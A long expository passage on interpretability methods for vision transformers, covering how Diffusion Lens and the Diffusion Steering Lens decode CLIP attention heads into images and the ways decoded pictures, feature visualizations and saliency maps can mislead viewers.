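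A person or a model still has to interpret the decoded images. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) decoded the vectors of text encoders into images in *Diffusion Lens*, then had ten annotators and GPT-4V answer roughly 66,560 questions about them, such as whether a certain object appeared. They list this work as a limitation of the method, but think that images allow richer interpretations. Because the images are described only after decoding, the descriptions are no longer restricted to a text pool.

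### What the image generator does

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by vectors that specify what the picture should contain. In most text-to-image systems those vectors come from a text encoder, but some systems use CLIP image embeddings. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov et al., 2023) describes one such system. Its image prior converts a text embedding into a CLIP image embedding, the diffusion model turns that embedding into a compressed picture, and a decoder expands the picture into pixels. To decode a head, researchers skip the image prior and give the diffusion model a vector taken from inside the image encoder.

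The version of Kandinsky described in 2023 used CLIP ViT-L/14 and also guided the diffusion model with text embeddings. Kandinsky 2.2 uses a larger CLIP encoder and, according to Hugging Face's *Kandinsky* guide, accepts only image embeddings at the generation stage, so no caption can influence the result. The image depends only on the supplied vector, the generator's settings and starting noise, and what the generator learned in training.

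### Diffusion Lens

A text-to-image system normally runs the prompt through every layer of its text encoder, applies the final layer normalization and passes the result to the generator. Diffusion Lens stops after layer $l$ and skips the remaining layers:

$$I = \text{Diff}(\text{ln}_f(h^l))$$

Here $h^l$ contains the vectors of all prompt tokens after layer $l$, $\text{ln}_f$ is the final normalization, $\text{Diff}$ is the generator, and $I$ is the image. The method adapts the logit lens by replacing the output matrix with the generator.

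The method requires no training. Toker and colleagues see this as an advantage over a learned projection, which could add information that the vector doesn't contain. The method does need the normalization, because the generator produced meaningless images without it.

Toker and colleagues applied the method to two systems, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, and generated four pictures per vector from different random seeds. In one set of examples, a cow was fully recognizable by layer 8 and a yellow dolphin by layer 16, but "A pink snail and an orange donut" was depicted correctly only at layer 24, the last. All of these pictures come from decoding the residual stream, which contains the output of every layer up to that point. They left individual attention heads to future research.

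Takatsuki and colleagues extended the method to an image encoder, the CLIP ViT-bigG/14 from Kandinsky 2.2. Images decoded from the residual stream began to resemble the input photograph around layer 30 of 48. Images decoded from single heads were much less informative, possibly because of the geometry of CLIP's embeddings.

### Why a single head is an unusual input

The image representation in ViT-bigG/14 is a sum of 817 vectors: one from each of 768 heads, one from each of 48 MLPs, and the initial class token. The generator learned from complete sums, but a single head's vector is usually much shorter and lacks what the other components contribute. Normalizing the vector corrects its length but can't restore the missing content.

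Some of that content is common to all images. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured the embeddings of MS-COCO photographs in CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model. The embeddings form a thin shell around a centre about 7.1 from the origin. Their distance from that centre averages 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Each image embedding is therefore a shared vector of length about 7.1 plus an individual vector of similar length.

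These figures imply that an image embedding has an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.68 with the shared vector, whereas a random direction in the same 512-dimensional space typically has one within about 0.04 of zero. A single head's vector need not be close to the shared vector. The final normalization adds its learned offset $\beta$ to any input, which may restore part of the shared vector, but the parts that other heads and MLPs write are still missing. The generator will produce a picture even though the resulting vector is unlike those in its training data.

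The numbers for ViT-bigG/14 may differ, but the basic mismatch doesn't depend on them, because no single component's output is a complete image embedding in either model.

### The Diffusion Steering Lens

Takatsuki and colleagues designed the Diffusion Steering Lens (DSL) to show one head's direct effect within a complete run of the encoder. It has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the encoder and record the target head's output, $x$.
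2. Run an image of random Gaussian noise through the encoder and record the outputs of all heads and MLPs. The target head's output in this run is $x^*$.
3. Run the noise image again, but replace the target head's output with $x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha(x - x^*)$, where $\alpha = 100$.
4. Replace the output of every later head and MLP with its recorded output from the noise run.
5. Pass the encoder's final vector to Kandinsky 2.2 and generate a picture in 25 denoising steps.

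The noise run supplies the outputs of all components except the target head. Since the noise image has no recognizable subject, any subject in the decoded picture should come from the target head or the generator.

Subtracting $x^*$ removes whatever the head writes on both images. The head from the first section writes (5, 0.2) on indoor photographs and (5, −0.2) on outdoor ones. If it writes (5, 0) on noise, the difference for an indoor photograph is (0, 0.2), which contains only the informative part. But noise doesn't resemble any photograph, so the head might write (3, 0) on it instead. The difference would then be (2, 0.2), and a component that is identical for all photographs would dominate the decoding again. Subtracting the head's average output over many photographs would avoid this problem, but the picture would then show how the photograph differs from an average one.

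Step 4 keeps indirect effects out of the decoded image by fixing the outputs of later components. In the toy model from the first section, head B adds half of head A's "striped" score to the "zebra" score. Suppose neither head writes anything on the noise image. Steering multiplies A's output from (2, 0) to (200, 0). If B recomputed its output, it would add (0, 100), and the decoded image would mix stripes with zebras. With B fixed at its noise-run output of (0, 0), the image shows only stripes. Fixing the later components also prevents them from processing an input a hundred times stronger than usual.

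Because of step 4, the picture can show only what the head writes to the class token. Anything the head writes to the image tokens could reach the final vector only through later heads, whose outputs no longer change in response. A head that mainly moves information between patches may therefore produce an uninformative picture even if it is important to the model.

### What a steering strength of 100 does

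Takatsuki and colleagues found that low values of $\alpha$ gave noisy images and that values above 10 gave stable ones. The published equations suggest why. They also imply that the method discards information about the size of a head's output, though Takatsuki and colleagues do not report this.

Let $r^*$ be the final class token of the noise run, before normalization. In the steered run, the target head's output is the only one that changes, so the final class token is

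$$v = r^* + \alpha(x - x^*)$$

The final normalization then divides $v$ by the standard deviation of its entries. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the head's difference $x - x^*$ dominates $v$, and the division cancels both $\alpha$ and the length of the difference, leaving only its direction.

Suppose that the noise-run vector $r^*$ is (3, 4) and that two heads have differences of (0.1, 0) and (1, 0). In this two-dimensional example, normalization divides a vector by its length and so keeps only its angle. Measured from the horizontal axis, the angle is 53° for $r^*$ and 0° for both differences.

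| $\alpha$ | Final vector, weak head | Angle | Final vector, strong head | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.1, 4) | 52° | (4, 4) | 45° |
| 10 | (4, 4) | 45° | (13, 4) | 17° |
| 100 | (13, 4) | 17° | (103, 4) | 2° |
| 1,000 | (103, 4) | 2° | (1,003, 4) | 0.2° |

At $\alpha = 100$, the normalized vectors are (0.96, 0.29) and (1.00, 0.04), with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The generator would probably turn them into similar pictures, even though one head's output is ten times as large as the other's. It would likewise probably produce similar pictures for a single head that responds strongly to one photograph and weakly to another.

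The table also shows that the weak head at $\alpha = 100$ gives exactly the same vector as the strong head at $\alpha = 10$. A very weak head may therefore still produce a noisy picture at $\alpha = 100$, but a clear picture doesn't distinguish a moderate contribution from a large one. The clear picture for L36H4 is thus no evidence that the head makes a large contribution. The length of $x - x^*$ is known before the multiplication, so anyone who publishes such a picture can print the length next to it.

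As $\alpha$ grows, the background $r^*$ from the noise run also makes up less of the final vector, and the generator's input approaches the normalized difference alone. In the limit, DSL is equivalent to applying Diffusion Lens to $x - x^*$ instead of $x$. The subtraction would then account for most of the difference between the two methods, and the background for very little. Comparing the DSL pictures with pictures generated directly from $x - x^*$ would test this.

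Steering preserves the sign of the difference, which TextSpan ignores and a singular value decomposition leaves arbitrary. If a head writes (−1, 0) relative to noise, the steered vector is (−97, 4), almost opposite to that of the strong head. But a vector that points away from "striped" doesn't specify any particular object or texture, so viewers may not be able to tell from the generated image that the head suppresses stripes.

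### Which encoders the method works on

DSL needs a generator trained on embeddings from the encoder under study. Kandinsky 2.2 takes embeddings from ViT-bigG/14, which have 1,280 numbers, so it can't accept those from ViT-L/14, which have 768. Two encoders with the same embedding size would not be interchangeable either, because training gives each its own coordinates.

This requirement complicates comparisons with the text methods. The phrase lists that Gandelsman and colleagues published describe heads in ViT-L/14, while the DSL images show heads in ViT-bigG/14, and head numbers don't correspond between the two models. A proper comparison would decode the same ViT-bigG/14 heads with both TextSpan and DSL. Takatsuki and colleagues list agreement with text-based methods as a question for future work.

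They also hope to extend DSL to encoders that lack a ready-made generator. Later work has made this more feasible. The decoders in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reconstruct images from frozen DINOv2 and SigLIP2 encoders at least as well as SD-VAE, a standard image compressor. Reconstruction quality was about the same across three sizes of DINOv2.

A decoder that reconstructs photographs well may need a different input from the one a head provides. The reconstructor in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) starts from a 14 × 14 grid of patch features with 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers in all, but a head's contribution to the class token is a single vector. Using such a reconstructor would require decoding what the head writes to every patch, which is different from the head contribution defined above.

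Takatsuki and colleagues caution that, even with a suitable generator, steering may change the content of the representation and the generator can introduce artefacts. They used eight ImageNet photographs and supported the method with two ablation tests. They leave decoding image tokens to future work. This would help with early layers, where much of what a head writes may not yet have reached the class token.

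### Optimizing an image to match a vector

One can also decode a vector without a generator, by searching for an image that the encoder maps close to it. The procedure in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels $p$ to maximize

$$\cos\left(V(A(p)),\, t\right) + \text{Reg}(p)$$

where $V$ is the image encoder and $t$ is the target vector, in that work the embedding of a text prompt. $A$ applies a random change, such as a shift in colour or added noise, at every step, so that the match doesn't depend on the exact value of each pixel. $\text{Reg}$ favours images with certain general properties. Feature visualization works in a similar way but maximizes the activation of a chosen unit. Setting $t$ to a head contribution would adapt the procedure to heads.

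Optimization works with any differentiable encoder, and its success is easy to measure by encoding the finished image and calculating its similarity to $t$. DSL doesn't include such a check, although one could encode its pictures too.

Decoding is difficult because many images match the same vector. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) explains that these include both natural-looking pictures and noise-like patterns, and that unconstrained optimization usually finds the noise-like patterns. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found the same for ordinary CLIP, but simple optimization recovered recognizable content when the encoder had been trained further to resist small, deliberate changes to its input.

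Vision transformers are particularly hard to visualize in this way. *VITAL* (2025) presents a new visualization method and compares it with earlier ones, most of which struggled to produce interpretable pictures for these models. VITAL's pictures were clearer, but the method still had trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

An optimized image may match the vector closely but be unreadable because of noise-like patterns. An image generator avoids these patterns because its training favours realistic pictures. Its output is easier to read, but it may still match the vector poorly, so realism is not evidence of a good match.

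### Steering learned features

The methods described so far decode a whole head at once, so if the head does several things, they all appear in one image. Some researchers instead decode smaller units called features. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions (the features) and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them.

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final ViT-bigG/14 embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Kandinsky 2.2 can decode embeddings from this encoder into pictures. Of the autoencoder's 163,840 features, about 58,000 were active on at least one picture. To show what a feature does, Daujotas took the embedding of a standard template picture, raised the feature to 7.5 times its highest observed activation, and generated a new picture from the edited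 embedding. The template provides the complete embedding that a single head lacks, and the viewer can compare the pictures before and after the edit.

A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen pictures clearly showed the intended change. Some features left the template almost unchanged, typically those for text or fine compression artefacts. An unchanged picture doesn't prove that a direction is meaningless, because the generator may be unable to render what the direction represents. Daujotas's pictures also don't show which heads wrote a feature, because the edits apply to the finished embedding.

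More recently, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used text descriptions instead of generated images. They worked with Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, which both connect an image encoder to a language model. They gave each model a blank white image, added a single feature to all the token vectors at a middle layer of the encoder, and prompted the language model to describe the image. Black images and random noise gave similar results. The layers after the edit ran normally, so the descriptions include indirect effects, which DSL removes.

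Ferrando and colleagues chose the steering strength on a validation set of 500 features. To test a description, they generated images from it and measured how often these activated the feature more than random photographs did, where chance is 50%. For Gemma 3, descriptions from steering alone scored 67.5%. Descriptions based on the five photographs that activated the feature most scored 72.3% with the inactive regions hidden and 79.1% with the active regions marked by a heatmap. Combining steering with the photographs raised these scores to 78.8% and 83.8%. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave substantially worse descriptions, so the descriptions did not come from the prompt alone.

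Steering scored lower on its own, but it avoided an error caused by objects that often appear together in photographs. For one feature, the photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of dense branches with small, dark berries. Because birds often appear on branches, photographs alone can't show which of the two the feature represents. Steering adds the feature to a blank image, which leaves out the birds that happened to be in the photographs.

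The procedure doesn't require the direction to come from a sparse autoencoder. One could add a head's difference $x - x^*$ to the encoder in the same way and get a description without a text pool or an image generator. The encoder would have to be part of a model that can describe images. Steering strength would also be an issue, as it is in DSL, because a description of an amplified vector doesn't show how much the head normally writes.

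## What looking at decoded images can and cannot show

People usually judge a decoded picture by eye before they measure anything, and they tend to use four criteria. The picture should be legible, resemble the input photograph, and agree with the picture decoded from the residual stream, and different heads should produce different pictures. Takatsuki and colleagues relied on all four when they compared Diffusion Lens with the Diffusion Steering Lens (DSL), so their comparison is useful for working out how much each criterion proves.

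### Comparing the two lenses by eye

Takatsuki and colleagues decoded heads of ViT-bigG/14 on eight ImageNet photographs. For each lens, they ranked the heads by how similar their decoded pictures were to the photograph and displayed the top six.

With Diffusion Lens, a few heads near the end of the network gave recognizable pictures. L47H14, in the last layer, produced something like a snake. The pictures from many other heads and MLPs looked much like one another and unlike the photograph, and didn't consistently match the picture decoded from the residual stream. With DSL, the top six looked more like the photograph and included heads from earlier layers, such as L36H4. Takatsuki and colleagues concluded that DSL gives the more reliable view of individual heads, and then tested this by ablation.

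The legibility of a decoded image adds little to that conclusion, because an image generator can make a realistic picture from an uninformative vector and may fail to make one from an informative vector.

Resemblance to the photograph is better evidence, because the generator never receives the photograph. If an object appears in both the photograph and the picture, information about it must have passed through the head, unless the resemblance is a coincidence, since DSL takes all other outputs from the noise run. But if all 768 heads produced pictures unrelated to the input, about 96 of them would still, by chance, resemble the correct photograph more than any of the other seven. A head whose pictures match all eight photographs is much stronger evidence, since the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 17 million.

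A lack of resemblance to the photograph doesn't count against a decoding, however. TextSpan described head L22H7 of ViT-L/14 in terms of the seasons, and an accurate picture of what such a head writes about a dog in the snow might be a winter landscape with no dog. Ranking by resemblance puts that picture near the bottom and favours heads that pass on the general content of the whole photograph. It could even favour a faulty method, because if the outputs of other heads leaked into every picture, all the pictures would look more like the photograph. DSL's noise run prevents this particular leak, but the ranking alone would not have revealed it.

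Agreement with the residual stream is an even weaker criterion. The final class token in ViT-bigG/14 is a sum of 817 vectors, and a single vector need not resemble the sum. If the vectors were orthogonal and equal in length, each would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{817}$, about 0.035, with their sum. The actual vectors differ in length and partly align, but an accurate decoding of most heads would still disagree with the decoded residual stream. Takatsuki and colleagues treat such disagreement as a reason to doubt Diffusion Lens, which seems too harsh.

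The near-identical pictures are a more serious problem for Diffusion Lens. If two heads write different vectors but their pictures look the same, the decoding has lost the difference. One would first need to check the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, in case the heads wrote similar ones. Shared starting noise could also make the pictures look alike, because the noise influences the layout. Varied pictures are not evidence that the decoding works, since a single vector produces different pictures from different noise. Two heads differ visibly only if their pictures differ more from each other than pictures of the same head made from different noise do.

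Comparing the pictures by eye supports the modest claim that DSL carries more information about the photograph from a single head into the picture than Diffusion Lens does. It does not establish whether the rest of the picture is accurate, and looking at the picture can mislead in several ways.

### Plausible pictures from poor inputs

A generator has to fill in whatever its input leaves unspecified. If a head's vector specifies only brown fur, the generator still has to add an animal, a pose and a background, which it bases on what it learned in training. A viewer can't tell from a single picture which details came from the head.

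The remedy is to generate many pictures from the same vector with different random seeds. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) did this in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, using a method called RCDM. They trained a diffusion model to generate images from an encoder's output vector, then sampled it repeatedly. They attribute whatever stays the same across the samples to the vector, and take whatever varies to be missing from it. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the same rule to a later encoder.

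Repeated sampling can reveal fine distinctions. Bordes and colleagues studied self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. During training, these encoders have a small extra network on top, called the projector, which users normally discard afterwards. Samples from the vector below the projector preserved the pose and size of an animal. Samples from the projector's output varied much more, so the projector had evidently removed this information.

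Applying the rule to heads takes some care. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate generator for each type of vector, so each generator could learn to use its input. They also re-encoded each sample and checked whether its nearest neighbour was the photograph that had supplied the vector. For DINO it almost always was, and the photograph's mean rank was 1.00. For a supervised encoder the mean rank was 5.65, so even a generator trained on one type of vector may follow its input less closely with some encoders than with others.

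Kandinsky 2.2, by contrast, was never trained to use the output of a single head. A property that varies across seeds could therefore still be present in the head's vector in a form that Kandinsky can't use, and a property that stays constant could be Kandinsky's usual response to unfamiliar vectors. To detect the second problem, one can decode random directions and other heads with the same seeds as a control. We should attribute a property to the head only if it is constant across the head's images and uncommon in the control images.

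The number of seeds also matters. Suppose the generator put grass in half of all pictures regardless of its input. With four seeds per head, the number Toker and colleagues used for text encoders, grass would appear in all four pictures for about one head in 16, or 48 of the 768 heads in ViT-bigG/14. With ten seeds, it would appear in all ten pictures for fewer than one head on average. Takatsuki and colleagues don't describe using more than one seed per head, so it's unclear which details of their pictures would recur across seeds.

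### Different pictures with one embedding

Even a picture that matches a vector perfectly is not the only picture that does. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, took a photograph $x_0$ and a target photograph $x_{tg}$, and searched for a change $\Delta x$ that minimized

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert f(x_0 + \Delta x) - f(x_{tg}) \right\rVert^2$$

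where $f$ is the image encoder. The search succeeded with changes too small to see. A church, golf carts, a cauliflower and a strawberry all ended up with nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a boy with a fish, and the model classified them accordingly. The main experiments used the ViT-H encoder of ImageBind, a model built on CLIP, but the procedure also worked on other vision transformers, including DeiT and Swin.

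This is possible partly because the encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. Around any photograph, there are therefore at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Changes in other directions alter the embedding rapidly, and the search uses these to reach the target before the photograph looks any different.

Salman and colleagues constructed these collisions by optimization rather than finding them among ordinary photographs. A generator that favours natural pictures seems unlikely to produce one by accident, but the risk is greater for pictures made by optimizing pixels.

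The result also matters for automatic similarity scores. Takatsuki and colleagues measured resemblance to the photograph in the output space of ViT-bigG/14, the encoder they were decoding. A high score means that the encoder represents the two images similarly, but they may not look alike to a person. It would be safer to repeat the ranking with a differently trained encoder and to check whether the score survives slight cropping or noise. Such changes should weaken a match that depends on exact pixel values but mostly preserve one based on visible content.

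Salman and colleagues also found pairs of images that look identical but have very different embeddings. So when two decoded images look the same, the underlying vectors may still differ. This is another reason to compare the vectors directly when several heads seem to produce the same image.

### Displaying the clearest heads

Published pictures are rarely a random sample. *When Geometry Aligns* (Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish, 2026), which studies the effects of mirroring the internal state of vision models, takes all its attention maps for real photographs from head 0 of the chosen layer. Faramarzi and colleagues explain that, in a preliminary inspection, this head's maps were comparatively compact and interpretable, with strong activation on foreground objects and little on the background.

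Because they are open about the selection, readers can see how it affects the result. When they mirrored the image tokens in the fifth block of a ViT-B/16, head 0's attention map moved to the mirrored position but stayed on the same parts of the object. They rightly limit this finding to the selected attention map, because they had chosen the head partly for its focus on objects. Elsewhere in the work, they avoided this selection problem by drawing example pictures uniformly at random from 105,000 generated images.

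Displaying the six most input-like heads in ViT-bigG/14 is a much stronger selection. If the similarity scores of the 768 heads followed a bell curve, the top six would lie roughly 2.4 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and readers could learn almost nothing about a typical head from them. Takatsuki and colleagues include further heads in their supplement and state how they selected the six. Many readers will need to keep that selection in mind when they look at the main figures.

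Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the rule for choosing heads before they decode anything, and by showing typical and poor results next to the best ones. Selection may not always distort the picture much. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on randomly chosen units and on units that earlier researchers had picked for their clear visualizations. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

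### Seeing what one expects

A viewer who sees a winding brown shape next to a photograph of a snake is likely to see the shape as a snake, but might have seen a rope or a river without the photograph. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call it confirmation bias when people approve an explanation because it matches what they think the model should have used. For example, they criticize the work that introduced integrated gradients, a method for marking the pixels that influenced a prediction. It presented maps with clear outlines around objects as better at reflecting the distinctive features of an image. A clear outline shows that the map agrees with human judgement about the photograph, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on the outlined object.

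Mucsányi and colleagues also point out that a surprising explanation is ambiguous. Suppose the decoded picture for a photograph of a husky shows only snow. The decoding may have failed, or it may correctly show that the head responds to the background. A viewer can't tell which just by looking at the picture, and a viewer who dismisses every surprising picture will never discover anything unexpected about the model.

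Blinding removes much of this bias. Viewers can describe the picture before they see the photograph, or try to pick the right photograph from a set of eight, where guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. Mixing in pictures from random directions shows how often viewers find meaning where there is none. A judge model can do the same task on a larger scale, but it needs the same precautions.

### Networks altered to show false pictures

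The problems described so far come from how people produce, choose and view pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether pictures can be wrong even when researchers follow the procedure correctly. The paper studies feature visualization, which optimizes an image to activate one unit, here a channel or neuron.

They first built a small circuit that makes a unit's visualization unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. It combines a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, a unit $D$ that responds to donuts, and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. In essence, the new unit $A$ computes

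$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero and $k$ is a large constant. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the donut term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, the image is synthetic at every step, so $E$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. The search therefore produces a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in every real photograph.

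Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional network, and could make the visualizations show whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 69.15% to 68.74%, because the classifier occasionally misidentified the type of input. A different method, which needed no classifier, added filters to a ResNet-50. These filters stay inactive on natural images but dominate at the much higher activations that feature visualization reaches. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

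In a deliberately altered network, a unit's visualization can fail to match its behaviour, but most networks have not been altered this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. If the visualization of a "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, the visualization should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of activations in each layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class.

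The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations from a cat visualization resembled those from a cat photograph about as much as the activations from a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a visualization that passed it could still mislead in another way.

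They also proved that the limitation is partly mathematical. A perfect feature visualization shows where a function reaches its maximum, and perhaps its minimum, but gives very little information about its values elsewhere. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^{10}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualizations are identical. But at $x = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is about 0.11. Someone who knows only the extremes therefore can't tell whether the response at another input is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

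The theorem generalizes this example. For several broad classes of functions, including neural networks, no way of interpreting the extremes guarantees better predictions than always guessing the midpoint. Knowing that the function is convex or always increasing doesn't help, because $f$ and $g$ are both convex and always increasing. A better guarantee is possible under much stronger assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how well people can predict the responses of units in a typical trained network from their visualizations.

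### How well pictures help people predict

Borowski and colleagues tested this with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants saw either feature visualizations of a unit in Inception-V1 or real photographs that strongly activated it, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more strongly. The new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations, which made the task as easy as possible.

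Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations, so the pictures contained useful information. With real photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included as a simple baseline, accuracy was 92%, and correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

Supporters of feature visualization might object that an optimized image could isolate a dog's eye, while photographs nearly always show the face too. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a harder task. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more strongly. The study had 323 crowdworkers and two experts, and each crowdworker saw only one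 type of reference image.

| Study and task | Feature visualizations | Real photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | Near chance |
| The same task with one reference image | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, choose between two covered versions | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Chance is 50% in every row. In the covering task, participants who saw no reference images scored 60%, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the most prominent object. Feature visualizations raised accuracy to 67%, but had no substantial advantage over photographs. Without the control group that saw no images, the 67% would have been compared with chance, and the visualizations would have seemed much more helpful.

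*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared a range of models, including later ones, in similar experiments. It found that individual units were no easier to understand in models that were larger, were trained on more data, or used a different architecture or training scheme. These experiments rest on the assumption that a network represents each feature in a single unit, so they do not show whether other parts of a network, such as directions in a head's output, are easier to understand.

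Success in one task also doesn't guarantee success in another. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a study in which people saw heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a classifier, then predicted its answers on new images. Some heatmaps helped them notice that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background. None helped them predict which ImageNet photographs a stronger model would get wrong. Standard measures of a heatmap's faithfulness to the model poorly predicted how much it helped people, and in two of the three tasks the relationship was negative. A picture may therefore be faithful without being easy to use, or the reverse.

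### Pictures that survive randomization

A quick way to test whether a picture depends on what the model learned is to destroy what it learned and make the picture again. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for saliency maps, which mark the pixels most relevant to a prediction. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

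Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized as before. These resembled the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that outlines shapes without a trained model. The maps had looked convincing because they outlined objects clearly, but the outlines came from the photograph. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially, so those methods passed the tests.

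The results for other methods are more relevant to judging images by eye. These methods multiply each pixel's value by a measure of the model's sensitivity to it, so their maps can show an object even when the model's weights are random. Consider a row of four pixels with values (0, 0, 9, 9), where the last two belong to an object. If the trained model's sensitivities are (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4), the map is (0, 0, 4.5, −3.6). If random weights give sensitivities of (−0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 0.5), the map is (0, 0, −3.6, 4.5). The signs are reversed, but both maps highlight the object and leave the background blank.

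Adebayo and colleagues observed the same effect in Inception v3. A bird remained visible in the maps after they randomized several blocks of the network. The maps still looked similar to the originals, but their rank correlation with the originals, taking signs into account, had dropped to about zero almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the task and the images. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed when the images were specially constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. An image of a single object on a plain background may be a poor test, since almost any map will highlight the object. Failing a randomization test on such images is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

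Passing the weight test is also limited evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on saliency maps from a new vision transformer called HiT and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomization, although one of its two similarity measures gave higher values than the other. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the trained weights, since a map could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

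### What carries over to attention heads

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, with either optimized images or heatmaps. A head decoding normally starts from a vector that the head wrote for a real photograph, so the theorem about maxima does not apply to it directly. A similar problem arises when someone generalizes from a few photographs to the head's overall role, because many different functions would give the same results on, say, eight inputs.

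Starting from real activations also offers some protection against the kind of circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built, because the encoder receives an ordinary photograph. DSL loses part of this protection when it runs the encoder on random noise. In principle, someone could alter a model to detect noise and make the target head write an arbitrary vector in response, which could dominate the decoded image after DSL's subtraction and amplification. Such manipulation seems unlikely in most research, but an outside auditor who doesn't trust the model's developer would have reason to repeat the decoding with other reference images.

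The check on natural processing transfers more easily. One can feed a decoded picture back into the encoder and see whether the same head writes a vector similar to the one it wrote for the photograph. If a decoded picture of a snake doesn't make L47H14 do this, it would be hard to accept the picture as a description of that head's contribution. A match would still be limited evidence, because the generator adds details that could activate the head for other reasons.

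Randomization tests need some adjustment for methods that isolate direct effects. Adebayo and colleagues randomized layers from the output downwards. DSL excludes indirect effects, so randomizing the layers above L36H4 should change its picture little, as long as the final normalization and projection stay intact. The informative test is to randomize the head itself and the layers below it, after which any resemblance to the photograph should largely disappear.

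A decoded image may bear some resemblance to the input even when the weights are random. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a classifier trained on the output of a random convolutional network can reach about 4% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Random weights evidently preserve some information about the image, so a few correct colours would not discredit the decoding method, but a clear picture of the right object would.

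Human prediction tests would also work for heads. Participants could look at a head's decoded pictures and then choose which of two new photographs makes the head write more strongly in the same direction. A second group could instead study the photographs that produce the strongest response, and a third could choose without seeing any examples. Results for individual units suggest that decoded pictures are unlikely to help participants more than these photographs do, but adding them to the photographs might still help, as steering did for the learned features that Ferrando and colleagues described.

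### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Decoded pictures are still useful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise using them alongside other methods, including real photographs. That advice fits head decodings well. Pictures aren't limited to the descriptions in a text pool, and a viewer can look through a whole layer's pictures in minutes. A false lead does little harm at this stage if someone tests it before relying on it.

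Bordes and colleagues, for example, generated images from the vectors of self-supervised encoders, which learn to give similar outputs for altered versions of a photograph, such as a version in black and white. When the input lost its colour, so did the samples made from the vector below the projector, and they also followed changes in the object's size. This suggested that the encoders keep information about such changes, although many researchers had assumed that the training removed it. Samples from the projector's output seemed to have lost the information about colour.

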